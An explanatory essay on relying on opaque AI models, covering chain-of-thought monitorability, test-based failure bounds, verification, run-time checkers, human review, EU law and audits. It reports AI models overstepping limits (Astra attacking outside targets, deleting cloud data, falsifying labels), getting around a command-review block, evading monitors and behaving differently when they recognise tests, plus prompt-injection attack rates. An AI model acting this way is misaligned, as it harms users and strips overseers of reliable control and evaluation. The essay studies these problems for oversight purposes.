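In November OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) gave a fuller answer. It found that some changes to architecture improve a model's ability to reason without writing, as the critics feared, and that better text prediction after the first stage of training does too. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase controllability. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor as they become more capable. The finding about text prediction is the most discouraging, because developers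 can choose not to loop layers but are unlikely to make their models worse at predicting text.

Around the start of October, OpenAI had dismissed Korbak, Balesni and a third researcher, Jasmine Wang. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information. They dispute its account, and Korbak believes he lost his job for raising concerns about monitorability. In an open letter, they argue that companies that rely on monitorability for safety should not go ahead with developments that reduce it further. OpenAI has since released a successor to GPT-6 Astra. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a post on the blog thezvi, the company found that the new model is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading such monitoring in some tests.

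These results also make it harder to base a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, on chain-of-thought monitoring. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) had already said developers would need to show that their models can't cause catastrophes without written reasoning.

### Training for informative text

Developers may be able to recover some of the monitorability they have lost. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) propose an extra stage of training that rewards the model for writing a chain of thought that is informative about its output. They measure this by mutual information, the amount by which reading the text reduces uncertainty about the output. If a model approves half of all loans, a reader who knows nothing else has 1 bit of uncertainty about each decision. If the text always lets the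 reader predict the decision with 95% confidence, about 0.29 bits remain, so the text supplies about 0.71 bits.

The method avoids training the model against a monitor, because that could teach the model to fool the monitor. Bakker and Anwar tested it on three models that had become less monitorable in different ways, including one that had learned during training to evade a monitor. Monitorability improved in all three.

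But text that is informative about a decision doesn't necessarily reveal its cause. "I will refuse this application" would predict the refusal perfectly without mentioning the manager's note. Rewarding informative text also doesn't make the model depend on writing it, so a model that can solve half-hour maths problems without writing anything would keep that ability.

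## Testing, formal proof and operating limits

Even when people can't explain a model by interpreting its weights or relying on its written reasoning, they can still count how often it fails. They can also prove that a particular failure never happens in some small systems, and limit the damage when it happens in others.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a bank's staff check its model's decisions on 3,000 applications and find no errors. The true error rate could still be above zero, because the bank may have been lucky. If the model fails on a fraction *p* of applications, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing *n* trials without a failure is

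(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials drops to 5%. It is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. For 3,000 trials the bound is 0.1%. If the model failed more than once in 1,000 applications, 3,000 trials would produce no failures less than 5% of the time.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed if none fails | Trials needed if one fails |
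|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | about 470 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | about 4,700 |
| One in a million | 3 million | about 4.7 million |

Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI simulated how it would handle 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, and a monitor graded any misbehaviour. No run reached the most serious grade, which covers misbehaviour as part of a broader plan. By the 3/n rule, the rate of such behaviour on tasks like these is probably below one in 18,000, which still allows for up to about 55 cases per million tasks, or 55 a day for a model that handles a million tasks daily. The monitor gave 34 runs the next grade down, which includes deleting cloud data without asking.

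The rule also holds only if the monitor catches every failure. If it catches only half, the bound doubles to 6/n. OpenAI's monitor relied on Astra's chain of thought to detect misbehaviour, which was less informative than the previous model's, so the true bound may be well above one in 18,000.

### Conditions that differ from the test

An upper bound on a failure rate holds only for the mix of cases tested. Apollo Research gave Astra a simulated research task in which it could falsify data labels. In 20,000 runs where the prompt explained what harm inaccurate data would do, Astra falsified none, which gives an upper bound of 0.015%. Without the explanation, it falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%. Testing only the first prompt would have given a sound bound for that prompt, but the rate for a slightly different one was more than ten times that bound.

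Rare inputs cause a similar problem even when conditions stay the same. If one applicant in 1,000 was born in a particular country, a sample of 3,000 applicants contains about three from that country. The model could make an error on every applicant in this group and still have an overall error rate of only 0.1%. To show that the error rate within the group is at most 0.1%, the bank needs to test 3,000 of its members. It would need about three million ordinary applications to find that many, or it could collect a sample for the purpose, but only if it already suspects that birthplace matters.

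A low failure rate on ordinary requests also offers little protection against attackers, who can keep searching for the rare inputs that cause failures. The security company Gray Swan tested Astra with attacks that hide instructions in web pages and other material an agent reads. It estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Models that recognise tests

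Tests of language models, unlike drug trials and crash tests, have to allow for a product that behaves differently because it has recognised the test. In September 2025 Apollo and OpenAI reported that training models not to act covertly also made them mention being tested more often. They found evidence that this awareness reduced covert behaviour, so part of the improvement might not carry over to real use. Apollo later found that Astra mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting.

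Remarks of this kind understate the problem, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) therefore asked models directly about 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use. They asked up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether the exchange served a practical need. A model's score is the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5. Twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three large American developers scored higher than its predecessors.

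Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit on recognition, since a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to spot one unprompted. This assumes that the models answer honestly. The scores also depend on which model wrote the transcripts of real use. All the models judged transcripts from Claude models more natural than those from other models, by enough to change the ranking.

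It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. Anthropic thought the effects in Claude Opus 4.8 were modest. When it suppressed the internal signs of test awareness in an earlier model, some kinds of misbehaviour, such as cooperating with harmful instructions, became modestly more common, according to a passage that thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. The same post raises the possibility that suspecting a test is part of how the model spots misuse, in which case it would do the same with real users.

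Even a modest effect matters for a bound on rare failures. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly whenever it does. Then only 300 of 3,000 clean trials are informative about ordinary use, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to 1%. Nobody can calculate this correction reliably, because nobody knows which tests a model recognised without saying so.

One remedy is to make tests harder to recognise, which is partly why OpenAI built its simulation from real tasks. A model asked to pick the real run from a pair chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean that it couldn't tell them apart. Astra still mentioned being tested in 9.6% of the simulated runs. It received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol in cases where neither model mentioned a test. Leaving out the other cases makes the comparison more convincing, but Astra may have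 recognised some of the remaining tests without saying so. *A Calibrated Instrument* also reports that an outside evaluator declined to give any assessment of one model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

### Proving a property for every input

Formal verification avoids sampling. Someone states a property, which is a set of inputs and a condition that the outputs must meet. A verifier, the kind of program used for the provable circuits described earlier, then tries to prove that the output meets the condition for every input in the set, or to find a counterexample.

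The toy loan network from the beginning is small enough to verify by hand. It takes income and debt on a scale from 0 to 1, and the bank refuses anyone who scores above 0.7. Suppose the bank wants a guarantee that the network refuses every applicant with an income between 0.3 and 0.5 and a debt between 0.7 and 0.9. There are infinitely many such applicants, but a verifier can work with ranges:

- The first neuron computes −income + 2 × debt − 0.2, which is at least −0.5 + 1.4 − 0.2 = 0.7.
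- The second computes 1.5 × income − debt, which is at most 0.75 − 0.7 = 0.05.
- The final total is 1.5 × the first − 0.9 × the second + 0.15, so it is at least 1.05 − 0.045 + 0.15 = 1.155.

A total of 1.155 corresponds to a score of 0.76, so the network refuses all these applicants. If the bank extends the range of debts down to 0.6, the property becomes false, because an applicant with an income of 0.5 and a debt of 0.6 scores 0.68 and gets the loan.

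This method is often inconclusive for larger networks because it bounds each neuron separately. If two neurons always have the same value, between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, but their ranges alone show only that it lies between −1 and 1. Verifiers therefore split the inputs into smaller sets and compute bounds for each. Halving the range of the two neurons narrows the bounds on their difference to ±0.5, and halving it again narrows them to ±0.25. The number of sets can grow exponentially, which is why verification becomes so slow for large networks.

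### From collision avoidance to image classifiers

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues verified properties of ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small neural networks used to advise an aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. One property was that the network must never output "no conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Each network has only 300 neurons and five inputs, yet some proofs took days and others never finished.

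An annual competition now uses the same networks as a standard exercise. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that entrants had 116 seconds for each ACAS Xu problem. In the main part of the competition, the best verifier solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems within the time limits, producing 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The field is also growing. Eight teams entered in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), and the 2026 results list 13 tools.

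The largest network in the 2026 competition was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but some of the problems for it allowed changes to only a single pixel. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, also contain operations that are harder to bound. The competition's image transformers had at most 76,000 parameters, compared with billions in current language models. Their designers had cut them down to two or three layers, and they classified only about 60% of ordinary images correctly.

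Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this may make it less accurate. One of the competition's classifiers labels 83.5% of a standard set of small images correctly. For 66.0% of the images, its label provably stays correct when every colour value can change by up to 2/255, which is barely visible. A network of the same design, trained differently to resist changes four times as large, labels only 57.2% of the unaltered images correctly.

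Verifiers are programs, and they have bugs. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and one from the winner. They reported none from the second-placed tool, which its creators made with Anthropic's Claude in two months. That is a small example of relying on an opaque model by checking what it produces. A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but a claim that none exists needs a proof. Ladner and colleagues want future tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

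### Why nobody can prove that a model does no harm

A verifier can only check a property stated in terms of the network's numerical inputs and outputs. For ACAS Xu, these numbers describe the positions and movements of two aircraft, so "never report that there is no conflict here" is easy to express. A bank could similarly specify that changing only an applicant's birthplace never changes the decision. A model proven to meet this requirement could still use postcode as a substitute for birthplace, because the requirement covers only changes to birthplace itself.

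"Does no harm" has no such translation for a language model. Whether an answer about drug doses does harm depends on who reads it and what they do next, and neither is among the model's outputs. Developers could train a second network to recognise harmful answers and prove that the first never produces one the second would reject, but the proof would only be as reliable as the second network. In one of the competition's problems, for example, one network generates a picture of a vehicle at a requested distance, and a second estimates the distance in the picture. The verifier checks that the estimate is close to the request, so a picture showing the wrong distance would pass if the second network mistakenly gave an estimate close to the request.

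Inputs are hard to define too. In another set of problems, a small network recognises when someone is asking a chatbot whether it is human. Researchers rephrased each question in many ways and turned every version into a list of 30 numbers. Verifiers had to prove that the network gives the right answer everywhere in the smallest box containing those lists. The box may include points that don't correspond to any sentence and may exclude rephrasings that nobody thought of. The proof also leaves out the much larger language model that converts sentences into numbers.

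### Limits on what a system may do

Engineers can sometimes prove that the system around a network is safe even when nobody can prove that the network itself is. For example, a network might steer an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. The operator could use the network only in conditions covered by tests, such as daylight and dry ground. A simple checker could monitor the aircraft's position and take control from the network if the aircraft strays too far. The system could also shut the network off when the camera fails. In either case, the system needs a fallback, such as braking to a stop and alerting the pilot.

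Suppose the safe area extends 8 metres from the centre line, the aircraft can drift sideways at no more than 1.5 metres per second, and the brakes stop it within 2 seconds. The aircraft can then drift at most 3 metres after the checker acts. If the checker always takes over at 5 metres from the centre line, the aircraft stays in the safe area whatever the network does. Engineers have to verify the checker, the brakes and these numbers, but they don't have to understand the network.

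In aviation, this arrangement is called run-time assurance. ASTM International's standard F3269 applies it to aircraft with functions too complex to verify by conventional means. Under the standard, a monitor with a higher level of assurance tracks the complex function and switches to a recovery function when the aircraft is about to leave its safe limits. Bank supervisors use a comparable cut-off called a circuit breaker.

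The guarantee depends on several assumptions. If the checker uses the same camera as the network, fog could mislead both, so the checker needs another source of data, such as satellite positioning. The fallback must also be safe from every state in which it might take over. Stopping is usually safe on a taxiway, but an aircraft in flight needs a different fallback. If the limit is too cautious, the checker could intervene every few minutes, which would make the network useless.

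For AI agents that write and run code, the checker is often another language model. OpenAI's coding tool uses one to review certain commands before they run outside a protected workspace and block those it judges unsafe. In a deliberately imperfect test setup, Sol tried to get around a block in 5% of runs at its highest setting, mostly by retrying a similar command, while Astra never did. Unlike the taxiway checker, the reviewing model has to judge what counts as unsafe, so the problem of defining harm arises again.

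Telling an agent about a limit is much weaker than enforcing it. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet, it still did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the targets might be simulated, so it might act differently with real ones. The agent incidents of 2026 show that containment can fail when a capable system searches for gaps in it, so developers also need other safeguards.

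### The argument that reliability is enough

Some philosophers think people can reasonably use a system nobody understands if it has proved reliable. In 2019 Alex John London made this case for medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still don't fully know why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible theories about how treatments work have also often turned out to be wrong. London concluded that medical AI should be judged mainly by careful tests of its accuracy, and that demanding explanations could deprive patients of more accurate systems.

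In *On AI, Prescription Drugs, and Managing the Risks*, the lawyer Matt Scherer (2017) gives an older example. Edward Jenner developed his smallpox vaccine in the 1790s, when most people blamed disease on foul-smelling air and nobody had discovered viruses. Scherer stresses that society accepted such treatments on the condition that companies test drugs thoroughly before selling them. He expects courts to demand more testing from companies whose AI can't show its reasoning. He admits that the cost would favour large companies, as it has in the drug industry.

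In 2018, Juan Durán and Nico Formanek generalized the argument, calling their version computational reliabilism. In their view, people are justified in believing the result of an opaque computer simulation if the process that produced it usually gives correct results. Besides test scores, the evidence they consider includes whether the results survive small changes in the assumptions, how well similar methods have worked in the past, and what experts in the subject think of the model. Durán and Karin Jongsma later applied the idea to medical AI.

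In *AI and the expert*, Amber Ross (2022) compares opaque AI with human specialists. A patient without similar training can't follow all of a doctor's reasoning, but can reasonably accept the diagnosis. Ross argues that people mostly want transparency as a sign that a system is trustworthy, so opacity may be acceptable if they can establish trust in some other way. She accepts that it may still be wrong to use an opaque model for hiring, where opacity could hide racial or gender bias.

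The comparison with experts has a weakness, because a doctor's reasoning is opaque to the patient but not to other doctors. A colleague can ask why she ruled out a second disease and recognise a bad answer. Nobody can check a large neural network's reasoning in this way. The comparison with drugs is closer, since sometimes nobody knows how a drug works. But the pill in the pharmacy is the same as the pill in the trial, and human bodies change slowly, whereas developers update their models every few months and users keep finding new uses for them.

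The main objection to relying on reliability alone is that tests establish how often a system fails only in the conditions tested, and without some understanding of the system, nobody knows which changes in those conditions matter. With Astra's false labels, for example, a few sentences in the prompt made the difference between no failures in 20,000 runs and 17 in 10,000.

Defenders can reply that explanations have the same weakness. A plausible but wrong theory of how a model works would give people false confidence in new conditions, which may be worse than admitting ignorance. Owners can instead restrict a system to the conditions they have tested, keep counting failures after release and withdraw it if the failure rate rises. Regulators already approve drugs similarly, for particular uses, and collect reports of side effects.

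The reply is convincing when the owner can tell that conditions have changed. A bank can compare each new form with the forms it tested and send unusual ones to a loan officer. It must also watch for changes that don't appear on the form, such as a recession that makes familiar applicants riskier, and it may learn of these only months later, when borrowers default. The developer of a general language model has a much harder task. Its users write about anything, some look for inputs that cause failures, and the model may behave differently when it detects a test.

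Partial understanding can suggest what to test. For example, Gao and colleagues predicted from their small bracket-closing circuit that very long lists would cause mistakes. A random sample of code might contain too few such lists to reveal the fault. Because they knew which inputs to try, they could confirm it with a handful of ordinary tests.

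## Human reviewers, outside auditors and the right to an explanation

Tests show how often a model fails, but not whether its decision about a particular applicant is one of the failures. Lawmakers and companies therefore often let a loan officer overrule the model, an applicant demand reasons, or an outside auditor inspect the system. None of these people can interpret a neural network better than its developers can, so they have to find its faults in some other way.

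### When review makes decisions worse

Suppose a bank's model decides 1,000 applications and gets 100 wrong. A loan officer checks them all and reverses 40% of the wrong decisions and 5% of the right ones. She corrects 40 mistakes but makes 45 new ones, so the bank would have done better without her. If the model got only 20 wrong and she reversed decisions at the same rates, she would correct 8 mistakes and make 49 new ones. A reviewer therefore has to be more selective as the model improves.

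Experiments suggest that this happens often. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of over 100 studies. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23 in Hedges' g (roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations). According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the combination gained 0.46 where people were better than the AI and lost 0.54 where the AI was better.

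*AutoAnalysis* (2026), an update from the same research group, finds the same pattern in newer studies. People working with AI outperformed people working alone by 0.53, but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. Results varied widely between studies, so these averages are a poor guide to any one workplace. They also give little information about which mistakes people catch. A bank might accept slightly more errors overall if its reviewers reliably stopped the worst ones.

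Experts can defer to a machine even when they have the evidence in front of them. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, with ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten ratings were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the supposed AI rating was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. The AI was simulated, so the experiment shows how strongly radiologists can defer but not how often they do so in hospitals.

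### Whether explanations help people spot errors

An obvious remedy is to show reviewers how the model reached its answer. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. The model was a weighted sum of either two or eight facts about each apartment. Some participants could see the weights, while others saw only the predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments and nearly the same predictions, so the main difference was how much of the model they could see.

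In the first experiment, people who saw the two-fact formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions for ordinary apartments no more closely than people who saw the eight-fact model as a black box. Participants then saw an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula's estimate was far too high because it added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who could see the formula corrected this estimate less than people who couldn't. The test statistics imply a gap of about 0.2 standard deviations, and of 0.3 to 0.4 in the second and fourth experiments.

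Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd apartment. In the third experiment, participants made their own estimates before they saw the model, and seeing the formula no longer made a difference. In the fourth, warning participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms had much the same effect. Both remedies take little effort, though the warning requires someone, or another program, to recognise unusual cases first.

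The visible formula did help the researchers themselves, who could see how much weight it gave to bathrooms and work out what sort of apartment would lead to a wrong prediction. A readable model may therefore be more useful to people who investigate it than to people who check its answers one by one.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed a flaw in earlier studies that seemed to show explanations help. In one, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with an AI that explained itself. But the AI alone was right 87% of the time, so people would have done better by always following it. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose examples on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission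 test.

On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw an explanation reached 88%. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks, even when a human expert wrote them. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people less accurate when the AI was wrong. This did not happen on the book reviews, perhaps because people found the AI's mistakes there easy to spot.

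These explanations may not have been faithful, but the apartment formula is evidence that faithful ones wouldn't work better, since it was a complete and exact account of the model. Similarly, in medicine, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations don't consistently stop clinicians from deferring to an AI, and sometimes increase their trust in wrong advice.

### Evidence instead of a verdict

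Other ways of helping reviewers have worked better. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people to check whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. An AI checker was right about 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of human raters. But on the 280 of the 1,918 sentences where the AI was least confident, the humans were right more often (71.3% compared with 60.5%). Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

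Jain and colleagues then gave raters different kinds of help with the uncertain sentences. Search results and quotations from web pages raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the AI had judged correctly, and did not lower it on those the AI had misjudged. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 85% when the AI was right, but made raters significantly less accurate than unaided ones when it was wrong.

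The combination of AI and human ratings reached 91.3% with the quotations. Part of that gain may have come from practice, because many of the raters had probably done the task before. In a later round, the combination reached 90.3% with practised raters who had no help. By then the quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing the AI's full output with its confidence did harm. A bank that tests its review process only once therefore can't assume it will keep working.

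*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a similar problem on 122 questions where a model had low confidence. Seeing the model's two best answers helped people when the model was right but didn't help meaningfully when it was wrong. People who answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the model's answers didn't show this pattern.

These results suggest that a loan officer should read the payslips and form her own view before she sees the score. She may then notice that someone left a zero off the applicant's income. She is much less likely to notice that the model marks down everyone born abroad by a few points, because each refusal will look like an ordinary borderline case.

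### Rules that require human oversight

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policies and guidance documents. Some restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, but an agency can avoid the restriction by having an official approve every decision. Others rely on officials to overrule the algorithm when it is wrong. Green cites evidence that American judges often overruled recommendations to release defendants and treated black defendants more harshly than white ones with the same score, the opposite of what reformers hoped. The strictest policies require "meaningful" oversight, but none of them defines it.

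Green also objects that such rules make a faulty algorithm look acceptable and shift the blame to front-line staff. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score has to change some sentences to improve them, so there is no reason to use one that may only confirm what a judge has already decided.

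Green proposes that agencies justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that their form of oversight works, and get public approval before they start. His claim that people can't reliably oversee algorithms is a little too strong. He mentions child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania who overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and Jain and colleagues later found a form of oversight that worked, at least for a while. But both cases support his demand for evidence, since nobody could have known in advance which forms of oversight would work.

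Financial regulators have begun to express similar doubts. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported in May that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board consider checking individual outputs an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI, and think firms should make someone responsible for the whole process. Jakubowski (2026), in *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales*, reported in February that industry participants saw existing controls under strain as AI agents moved into core processes.

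### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act classifies the credit scoring of individuals as high-risk. Under Article 13, the provider of such a system must make it transparent enough for the bank to interpret its output and use it properly. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy, limits and known risks and, where applicable, include information that helps explain its output. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively, which includes being able to understand its limits, interpret or disregard its output, and stop it. Neither article requires anyone to explain the network's inner workings.

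Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. This requirement may not achieve much. Green cites research in which the bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the system.

Article 86 gives the applicant the right to demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions based on most kinds of high-risk system, if they have legal or similarly significant effects and she believes they harm her health, safety or fundamental rights. The bank must provide the explanation, though it may not have built the model.

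An amendment in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Article 86 is in a separate chapter and was originally due to start on 2 August 2026. But it depends on the same high-risk classification, so it is doubtful how much an applicant can do with it before December 2027.

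Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data.

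The court suggested that a company could satisfy this duty by telling the person how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different. A complex formula or a description of every step of the calculation would not be enough. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much to disclose.

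An earlier ruling closed part of the loophole that Green describes. In a 2023 judgment about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same court held that a score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A lender therefore can't avoid the rules just by having an employee approve whatever the score implies.

### Whether a post-hoc explanation is enough

The words "actually applied" rule out an explanation that is merely plausible, but a post-hoc explanation can be true. In the toy loan network, an applicant with an income of 0.4 and a debt of 0.7 scored 0.794, above the bank's limit of 0.7. Rerunning the network shows that she would have scored 0.693 with a debt of 0.54, or 0.699 with an income of 0.61. Either change would have got her the loan. The bank could tell her this without understanding any of the network's neurons, and it could do the same with a much larger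 network. A SHAP attribution alone wouldn't be enough, because the same attribution can occur whether paying off debt would raise or lower the score.

The bank still chooses which changes to mention. If a different postcode would also have reversed the refusal, an explanation that mentions only debt is true but omits the reason she might want to challenge. The ruling gives her grounds to argue that the bank must also disclose the effect of her postcode, but she would have to suspect that effect before she could raise it.

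She also can't check the bank's explanation by herself. As Le Merrer and Trédan argued in *Remote Explainability Faces the Bouncer Problem* (2020), a company can invent a rule that refuses her for a permitted reason and present it as the real one. Nothing in a single decision would contradict the invented rule. Two applicants might find a contradiction by comparing their explanations, but few people would have the opportunity.

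An explanation is most likely to help people catch mistakes about themselves, such as a repaid debt still listed as owed. It is much less likely to expose unfair treatment of a group. In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, Kroll (2018) similarly objects to relying on an individual right to explanation, because group fairness depends on how a system treats many people.

### What auditors can find out

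An auditor can look at many decisions at once. Her access determines what else she can find, as Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). The table uses their main categories.

| Access | What an auditor can do | What she may still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Change one fact and compare the outputs, or count failures | Rare failures, and behaviour the model shows only outside audits |
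| Weights | Calculate which inputs are most likely to cause failures, study internal activity, or retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities | Faults that current tools can't detect, and what the developers knew |
| Documents and staff | Check the training data, earlier test results and reasons for design choices | Faults the company never noticed or recorded |

An auditor can answer some questions just by querying a model. To find out whether a loan model responds directly to birthplace, for example, the auditor can run 10,000 real applications twice, changing only the birthplace the second time. But a dishonest company could build a model that behaves differently when tested. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues demonstrated this in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019) with a model that made racially biased decisions about realistic cases but switched to harmless rules when it detected the artificial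 inputs that explanation tools generate. An auditor with the source code could look for the switch.

Access to weights and training data seems to help with language models as well. In the planted-flaw exercise that Amodei described, four teams looked for a hidden objective in a model. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) reports that the three teams with the weights and training data found it, while the team that could only query the model did not. Only one team lacked that access, so the result is suggestive at best. It also doesn't show that the weights made the difference, because searching the training data was one of the methods that worked.

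Auditors can also learn a lot from records of outcomes, without access to the model. ProPublica compared COMPAS scores with later arrests and found that, among defendants who were not rearrested, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have received a high-risk score. Kroll notes that if a score means the same risk for everyone, this gap follows mathematically from the two groups' different arrest rates.

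Suppose 60% of people with a high score and 20% of people with a low score are rearrested, whatever their race. In one racial group of 1,000 people, half receive high scores. Of the 600 who are not rearrested, 200 had high scores, or 33%. In another group of 1,000, only 200 receive high scores. Of the 720 who are not rearrested, 80 had high scores, or 11%. An auditor would correctly find a large gap, even though each score corresponds to the same risk of rearrest in both groups. Access to the model's weights wouldn't settle whether the gap is acceptable, which is a moral and legal question.

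AI companies have promised outsiders more access. In September 2026, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed that companies embed independent evaluators, and Anthropic committed to doing so. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment. An evaluator who works inside a company can question staff and see results that the company might not publish. This access will be much less useful if the company can decide what the evaluator reports.

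Later that month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and auditing internal controls differs from auditing a model, because a company can follow all its procedures and still release a model with a fault that none of them detects.

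### Safety cases

An auditor needs to know what the company claims about its system and why. Engineers in aviation and other safety-critical fields set this out in an assurance case, which Kroll describes as a document meant to convince a sceptical expert that a system works as intended. A safety case is an assurance case for the claim that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use.

The taxiing aircraft described earlier shows how one works. The main claim, that the aircraft never leaves the safe area, depends on three smaller claims about where the checker takes over, how fast the aircraft can drift and how quickly the brakes stop it. Engineers can test each claim. The argument doesn't rely on how the neural network works, so the network's opacity doesn't weaken it.

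Such an argument is harder to make for a general language model. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes several ways to try. A developer can argue that the model is incapable of causing a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, or that it is trustworthy enough not to cause one even though it could. The first argument fails as models grow more capable. The third is the most vulnerable to opacity, because it relies on the model behaving as well in use as it did in tests.

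OpenAI's reasons for releasing GPT-6 Astra were mostly of this third kind, since the company regards the model's good behaviour as the main protection. An auditor who set out the argument as a safety case would have to include the claim that Astra behaves the same whether or not it recognises a test. Apollo's findings leave that claim with little support. A safety case makes missing evidence harder to overlook, but it can't supply that evidence. The developer also usually writes the safety case, so someone else with enough access has to check whether each claim is true.

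### Do people meet the same standard?

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, ask whether critics hold AI to a double standard. A loan officer might explain a refusal by saying that the applicant's debts were too high. Nobody asks how the officer's neurons produced the decision, and psychologists have found that people are often wrong about the causes of their own decisions. Zerilli and colleagues conclude that AI decisions should come with the kind of reasons people give each other, and that it is unfair to also demand a detailed account of the system's internal workings.

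Tshilidzi Marwala replies to this sort of argument in United Nations University's *Rational Opacity*. He accepts that human institutions have always been opaque but points out that people can question a flawed human judgment, appeal against it and, if they persist, overturn it. An algorithm that makes millions of decisions a day gives them little chance to do this. A fault in a shared model can also affect every applicant at every branch, whereas a prejudiced loan officer harms only the applicants she sees.

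These are good reasons for stronger safeguards, but they don't show that the safeguard has to be an explanation of the network. A bank can allow appeals against a model's decisions if it employs enough people to hear them. The model is also easier to test than a loan officer in one respect, because the bank can run it again with only the applicant's birthplace changed. A loan officer shown the altered form could be influenced by her memory of the original.

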